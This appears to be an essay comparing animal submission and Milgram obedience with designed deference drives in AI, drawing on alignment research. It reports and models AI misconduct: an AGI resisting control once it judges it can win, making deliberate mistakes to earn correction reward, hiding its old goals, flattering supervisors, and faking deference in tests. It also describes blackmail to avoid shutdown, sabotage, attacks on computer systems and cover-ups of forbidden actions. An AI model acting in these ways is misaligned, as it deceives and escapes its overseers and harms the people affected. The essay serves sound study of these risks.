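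An animal that submits gives up food, a mate or a fight, whereas Milgram's participants followed spoken instructions to carry out a long series of unfamiliar actions against a third party. Nothing in the submission of wolves, fish or mice resembles that. A trained dog might be a closer parallel, but it learns obedience from people and does not inherit it from the way its ancestors submitted to one another.

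Fear of confrontation is the most plausible connection between obedience in Milgram's experiments and submission. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that divided the versions of the experiment by whether participants had to clash openly with the experimenter to stop. On average, 55% of people went to the end when stopping required a clash and 11% when it did not. Avoiding a clash with a superior looks like submission, but the versions also differed in other ways. For example, when two experimenters disagree, a participant can stop without a clash, but he also no longer has a clear instruction to continue.

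Fear of injury seems to have had little influence on obedience. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) tested this by telling some participants that they would soon change places with the learner and receive shocks for their own mistakes. Nearly all of them still pressed every switch, much like the participants who expected no reversal. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But a person who was mainly weighing the risk of injury, as an animal in the hawk-dove game does, should have worried about shocking someone he was about to change places with.

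Human obedience and animal submission may still share an origin. Evolution can put an old mechanism to a new use, and the dread of offending a superior may have begun as a fear of being attacked by one. But the experiments cannot show whether that dread evolved this way or came from years of training by parents and teachers. To support a common origin, researchers would need to show that the circuits that make a mouse or a zebrafish give up also respond when a person takes instructions from someone who poses no threat.

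## What can the designer of a deference drive take from these cases?

A designer could borrow from animal submission or human obedience, whether or not the second grew out of the first. The table applies the five tests to the main kinds of yielding.

| | Yields to whom? | Yields what? | Even when stronger? | Even unobserved? | Accepts correction or shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal submission** | Whoever would probably win a fight | Food, mates or space, but not the wish for them | Not for long, because a challenge pays once victory is likely enough | Often not, since chimpanzees take food that a dominant can't see | No, because defeat changes what the loser does and not what it wants |
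| **Appeasement** | Whoever might attack | Little, since a display can calm a rival at almost no cost | No, because macaques stop signalling once they win often enough | No, because a display needs somebody to see it | No, because a calm dominant has less reason to interfere |
| **Domesticated dogs** | Mainly people who raised or feed them, as far as tests show | Contested food, and actions on command | Unknown, because owners control food and breeding | Often not, since dogs take forbidden food in the dark | Partly, because schools can retrain guide dogs, which could hardly prevent it |
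| **Deference to prestige** | People whose skill others seem to value | Attention, beliefs and techniques | No, because a pupil who overtakes her teacher has less to learn | Yes, because the pupil wants the skill for herself | Only within the skill, because she still chooses her own goals |
| **Milgram-type obedience** | Whoever seems to be in charge | Actions, since many people went on objecting | Possibly, because the experimenter had no power to punish | Less, since only 9 of 40 fully obeyed orders by telephone | Orders to stop worked, but people had little wish to continue |

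No case in the table passes every test, and in none of them does an animal or person let another change its goals when it could have prevented this. But a designer can copy just one part of a behaviour, and she can write a reward function that no gene could produce.

### A drive to yield to the stronger

The most obvious thing to copy from animals is a drive to yield to the stronger. Suppose the designers of a brain-like AGI reward it for giving way in a conflict with a person, and make the reward larger the stronger that person seems. From experience, the AGI estimates q, its chance of getting its way if it resists. Yielding earns it 40(1 − q) units of reward. Resisting earns 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 20q on average. It does better to yield only if

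40(1 − q) > 20q, or q < 2/3.

A new AGI that its developers can switch off at any moment might put q at 10%. Yielding is then worth 36 and resisting 2, so the AGI would seem docile. As it learns to persuade people or to copy itself onto other computers, its estimate of q rises. At 90%, resisting is worth 18 and yielding only 4, so it would resist. It has followed the same rule throughout, like a subordinate animal that attacks when its odds improve.

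Making the reward for yielding ten times as large would move the point of rebellion from 67% to about 95%, and making it a hundred times as large would move it to 99.5%. No reward of this form can remove that point, because the reward falls to zero as q approaches 100%. An AGI that foresaw this might try to stay weak, since yielding to someone strong is worth up to 40 and winning is worth at most 20. Its developers would not welcome that, because they want it to become more capable. The drive would also make the AGI yield to a thief who had seized its computers.

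One repair is to hard-code the rank estimate, so that the reward for yielding is always what it would be at q = 10%. Another is to ignore rank and give the AGI a flat reward of 30 units whenever it accepts a correction. The table compares both repairs with the original drive.

| AGI's chance of winning | Resisting | Yielding, rank estimated | Yielding, rank fixed | Accepting correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
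| **10%** | 2 | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| **50%** | 10 | 20 | 36 | 30 |
| **90%** | 18 | 4 | 36 | 30 |
| **99%** | 19.8 | 0.4 | 36 | 30 |

Both repairs keep the AGI compliant at any strength, at least with these numbers. Unlike Nelson's mice, an AGI with a fixed rank could not become bolder through a change in its standing. The designers would have to fix only the number in the reward function, because fixing the AGI's actual belief about its strength would make it misjudge what it could do and plan badly.

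However, a fixed rank has to belong to a particular person, so the code needs a cue to recognise her, and an impostor could copy that cue. The AGI would also yield to her on everything, including an order to hurt a third person, much like the obedient participants in Milgram's experiments.

Rewarding the acceptance of correction comes closer to what the designers want, but it gives the AGI a reason to need correcting. Suppose good work earns 20, careless work earns 5 and accepting a correction earns 30. Careless work followed by a correction then earns 35, so the AGI earns more by making mistakes on purpose. The designers could reward it equally whether or not anyone corrects it, but that produces the indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues, which has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. The code must also detect acceptance. If it checks only that the AGI agrees and stops, the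 AGI can do both and keep a hidden copy of its old goals.

Both repairs could also fail with a more capable AGI, because it can do more with its freedom. If getting its way becomes worth 50 instead of 20, resisting with a 90% chance of success is worth 45, which is more than either reward. To prevent this, the designers would have to set the reward above anything the AGI could ever gain by resisting.

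A commenter on Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposed instead making AIs averse to risk and paying them to cooperate. Suppose such an AI values a modest but guaranteed payment at 19, control of the world at 20, and a failed rebellion at nothing. It should rebel only if its chance of success is above 95%. This bargain resembles the one that keeps a cichlid helper working, in that the subordinate has something to lose.

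Byrnes replied with a case in which people ask the AI how to stop a rival company from releasing a dangerous superintelligence. If they reward the AI for advice that sounds good, that is what it will give them. If the AI itself fears the disaster, giving honest advice is a better option than rebelling only if people are more likely to succeed with the advice than the AI is to succeed by rebelling. Byrnes thinks no one could count on that, because protecting the world would be too hard.

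### Why an appeasing AI would flatter

A drive modelled on appeasement would reward the AI for reducing its supervisor's displeasure. Suppose the AI finds a serious error in its own report after she has praised it. If it admits the error, her displeasure rises by 6 points, then falls by 2 when it makes the correction, for a reward of −4. Saying nothing earns 0, and complimenting her briefing earns 3. The compliment earns the most however serious the error is, because the reward depends on her mood and not on the report.

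An appeasing AI would learn to withhold bad news, which its supervisor needs in order to know what has gone wrong. This hardly matters among macaques, because a dominant monkey needs to know only that the subordinate will not fight.

Byrnes expects much the same from a drive for approval. He imagines an AGI whose programmers use software that recognises a man called Hugh on video to make him the person it admires. This gives them more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire, but they cannot so easily choose which of Hugh's preferences the AGI adopts. The AGI had been honest on only some of the occasions when Hugh showed approval. Byrnes therefore expects it to learn how to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it seems to Hugh helps it predict what he will do next.

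In his view, an AGI that wants people's immediate approval will tell them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy, while one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them.

### Do approval-based motives survive an imbalance of power?

Byrnes wavered for a long time over whether human-like motives would restrain a superintelligence, and he presents his reasoning as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

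The pessimist argues that people behave well because they might be found out. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. Among people of roughly equal power, getting caught is plausible enough for that thought to influence behavior. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and nothing would then hold it back. If it craved admiration, it could make people adore it, then alter their brains so that they adored it more than any human now can.

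The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which does not depend on what other people will do. Trying to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character gives a person no reason to brainwash that figure into liking him.

The pessimist argues that pride lasts only if real encounters renew it now and then, because people start to behave badly or irrationally in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Perhaps the need for renewal is only a setting in the human brain that programmers could change.

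The pessimist doubts it because training poses a dilemma. Suppose people label the AGI's actions as honest or dishonest, and the labels shape its gut reactions. If they never stop, new technology will eventually create situations in which people label actions wrongly, and the AGI will learn to do whatever people label honest instead of being honest. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept, but leans towards continuing to label, as human societies do.

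The optimist's best argument comes from examining the fear of being caught. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will contradict people in public when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows it annoys them. He concludes that he is mostly protecting his self-image as honest and correct. By contrast, an AGI that only feared detection would wait until it had a really good plan.

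Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only if the designers set them up in the right way. His main evidence is the introspection of one man, who describes himself as more neurotic than most and has never had the opportunities a superintelligence would have. Kochanska's study supports the optimist a little on how an AI would behave unobserved, because children who complied willingly in front of their mothers also tended to behave well alone. But the mothers were still far stronger than their children, so the study doesn't show whether good behavior would last if the children had more power.

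### Truth-seeking or corrigibility?

Byrnes would start from a liking for something other than approval. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires are connoisseurs, or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and wants to be like them. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed in the second way. He has always hated being confused and enjoyed working things out, and this grew into pride in telling people what he had found. He would give an AGI the same dislike of confusion and a version of human social drives without the spite.

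The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how the world might avoid disaster from superintelligence and discuss the options with people, including ones they did not want to hear about. He prefers this to a corrigible AGI, by which he means an assistant that helps people with whatever they are already doing.

One of his two main reasons is strategic. He assumes that when one group builds a brain-like AGI, others will follow within months or a year or two, and that somebody will soon release one that escapes control. Most people would not be using their assistants to prevent this. His inner optimist objects that the few who are trying could have assistants too, and his inner pessimist replies that they are too few.

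The other reason, which Byrnes considers more important, concerns what programmers can build. Approval-seeking leads to sycophancy or brainwashing. An AGI that took pride in being helpful might still be sycophantic, because few people think it helpful to be pressed on a disagreement they have offered to drop. If the designers made it willing to keep pressing, they would have built the truth-seeker. A sycophantic AGI could still be useful on tasks whose results people can check, but Byrnes doubts that any such task would prevent the disaster.

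He concludes that aiming for corrigibility is "strictly worse and harder" than building a truth-seeker, but he expects the truth-seeker to fail too. People might ignore its warnings. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape and act on its own judgment, and if it cared too little, it would do the work badly. His strategic argument also weakens if AGI develops more slowly than he assumes. And the assistant he rejects goes beyond what Soares and colleagues require for corrigibility, so a truth-seeker that let people correct it and switch it off could still be corrigible in their sense.

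### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose only goal is to empower a particular person or group, the principal, to understand, correct and control it. Earlier proposals mostly treated corrigibility as a restriction on some other goal, such as curing cancer, and that goal gave the AI a reason to resist correction. An AI with no other goal would not have that reason. It would protect itself only because its principal could not use it if it were broken, and an order to shut down would immediately override that self-protection.

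Several kinds of good behaviour are supposed to follow from the single goal. The AI obeys an order to draw cats, although the pictures give nobody more control over it, because ignoring an order would take away one of the principal's ways of correcting it. If it finds a refrigerator door open, it closes the door because spoiled food cannot be recovered, then reports this in case the door was open for a reason. If its principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, it should not donate the unexpired tins to a food bank, even though that would be kind. The goal should also prevent flattery, because a principal who hears only good news is less able to correct anything.

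Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself. An AI that is 90% corrigible might want to help people find and repair its remaining faults, whereas an AI with slightly wrong moral values would defend those values. If true, this is the strongest reason to aim for corrigibility rather than good values, but Byrnes considers the idea wishful thinking.

Harms himself has since become less confident about it, though he still favours the general strategy. A small change to an AI's program may greatly change how corrigible it is, so engineers could not count on improving its corrigibility step by step. He also discarded his formula for measuring a principal's power. It subtracted a term for how well things turn out when a person's orders match her real values. Since orders usually do match values, an AI could score highly by ruining the world.

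Harms called his own proposal "extremely dangerous" in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser. He also said that essentially nobody had tested the idea. An AI with no values of its own would serve a wicked principal as readily as a good one. Potham and Harms therefore propose certifying principals, holding them legally liable and imposing technical limits that no command could override.

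The tests proposed for corrigibility would also suit other kinds of engineered deference. In one, a principal gives a language model detailed instructions for dealing with the public and later issues a conflicting order, to see which the model follows. In another, the model is given an apparent chance to gain by betraying its principal. The tests would be repeated on models of increasing size to find out whether corrigibility survives as ability grows.

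Harms and Byrnes disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of AI. A language model is trained on millions of sentences about correction and control, so its developers can describe the goal to it in words, though they may have to work around associations it learned from that text. Potham and Harms suggest a made-up word, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigibility" with unhelpful ideas such as balancing many people's interests. Byrnes is considering a brain-like AGI, whose innate drives have to work before it understands any words.

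### When should an AI refuse?

A guide dog refuses to step in front of a car, but it does not choose where its handler goes or resist retraining. An AI could have similar limits, so that it may refuse to help but never prevents people from acting, correcting it or switching it off. If an operator asked it to send a pensioner's savings to a suspicious account, it would openly refuse, but the operator could still make the transfer without it or have it retrained.

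The refusal has to be open, unlike the secret disobedience of some people in Milgram's telephone experiment. Anthropic has a similar rule for its Claude models. According to the passages quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and never secretly do worse work than it could.

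Potham and Harms would not allow their AI even this much. In one of their examples, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They classify this as a failure because the AI is pursuing a goal other than its principal's power to correct it. Their position is consistent, but it leaves only the principal and the technical limits to prevent harm. Bounded refusal lets the AI help prevent harm, at the risk that it will refuse when it is mistaken.

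The analogy with guide dogs has limits too. A dog that stays on the kerb usually leaves everyone safe, but an AI that stopped running a hospital ventilator would endanger the patient. An AI could also obstruct correction by refusing to help engineers retrain it, so its freedom to refuse should not cover orders to stop or to assist with a correction. Trainers can teach a dog which obstacles to avoid by walking into them, but they cannot stage every situation in which an AI ought to refuse.

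### Could people domesticate AI?

Domestication seems a promising model because it doesn't require an animal to understand morality. A dog can live safely in a family without knowing why biting the postman is wrong, and the law can hold its owner responsible if it bites him. Societies also ban animals that are too dangerous to keep. All of this could apply to AI systems that remain under their owners' control.

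In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that people should expect no better behaviour from AGI than from trained animals and well-behaved humans. Even a robot waiter would need independence, imagination and the ability to keep learning, and these same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. Continued learning could also wear away its "factory settings". Minai would therefore settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone.

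That standard is tolerable for dogs because one dog can do only limited harm. If AI systems made a billion decisions a day and 99.99% were acceptable, 100,000 a day would be unacceptable. Most of those might be trivial, but one could be catastrophic if the system were powerful enough. Minai may be right that nobody can do better, but if so, his argument is as much a reason not to build such systems as to lower expectations.

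Selection would also work differently on AIs, because they might recognise the test and fake deference. The Siberian foxes could not guess what the experimenters wanted and act tame until they had bred. Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate AIs, of which 100 are truly deferential and always pass. If 2% of the others also pass, 85% of the AIs that the developers keep will be truly deferential. If the others become better at recognising the test and half of them pass, the figure falls to 18%. Developing new AIs from those kept would then mainly spread the ability to pass the test.

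Developers have some advantages over fox breeders, since they can copy an AI exactly, inspect its internal workings and go through many generations quickly. But they would have to select for deference itself, whereas the fox breeders selected for friendliness. They would also need to keep control of the selection process, which a stronger AI could take from them.

### Deference in today's language models

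Companies already train language models to defer, using text and feedback rather than an innate drive. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over ethics and helpfulness. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The document mostly explains the reasons for the behavior it describes, but it sets firm rules for a few high-stakes matters.

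*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training makes a model accept shutdown. In one fictional scenario, a company is about to wipe an AI that has learned from emails that an executive is having an affair. The AI can blackmail him to save itself. Other scenarios tempted the model to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Unlike Milgram's experiments, these tests don't measure whether the subject will hurt a stranger when told to. A model that did whatever anyone told it could pass the blackmail test and might still hurt a stranger on request.

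Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers under added instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective set of instructions told the model to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans, which is close to what a guide dog does. The resulting answers reasoned more about ethics, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

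In the training that carried over best to other situations, a user described his own ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. This training reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as much as the largest set of direct examples did, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit, where training on scenarios like the test had done little. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal.

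In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can determine what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Examples of good behaviour in the training data therefore do not show why a model behaves well.

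The trained deference also depended partly on which character the model was playing. Sonnet 4 behaved better in one scenario when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under other names the model falls back on what it learned from science fiction. They warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that the methods might work less well on more capable models. Anthropic could still retrain or withdraw every model they tested, so the results provide little evidence about deference in a model stronger than its overseers.

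Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about the same company's models in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had found only that some training carries over much better than other training. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

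He also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So supervisors who read only what a model writes will find it harder to tell willing deference from deference that lasts only while the model is watched. Lindsey's team is working on methods to inspect a model's internal activity, which nobody could do with Milgram's participants.
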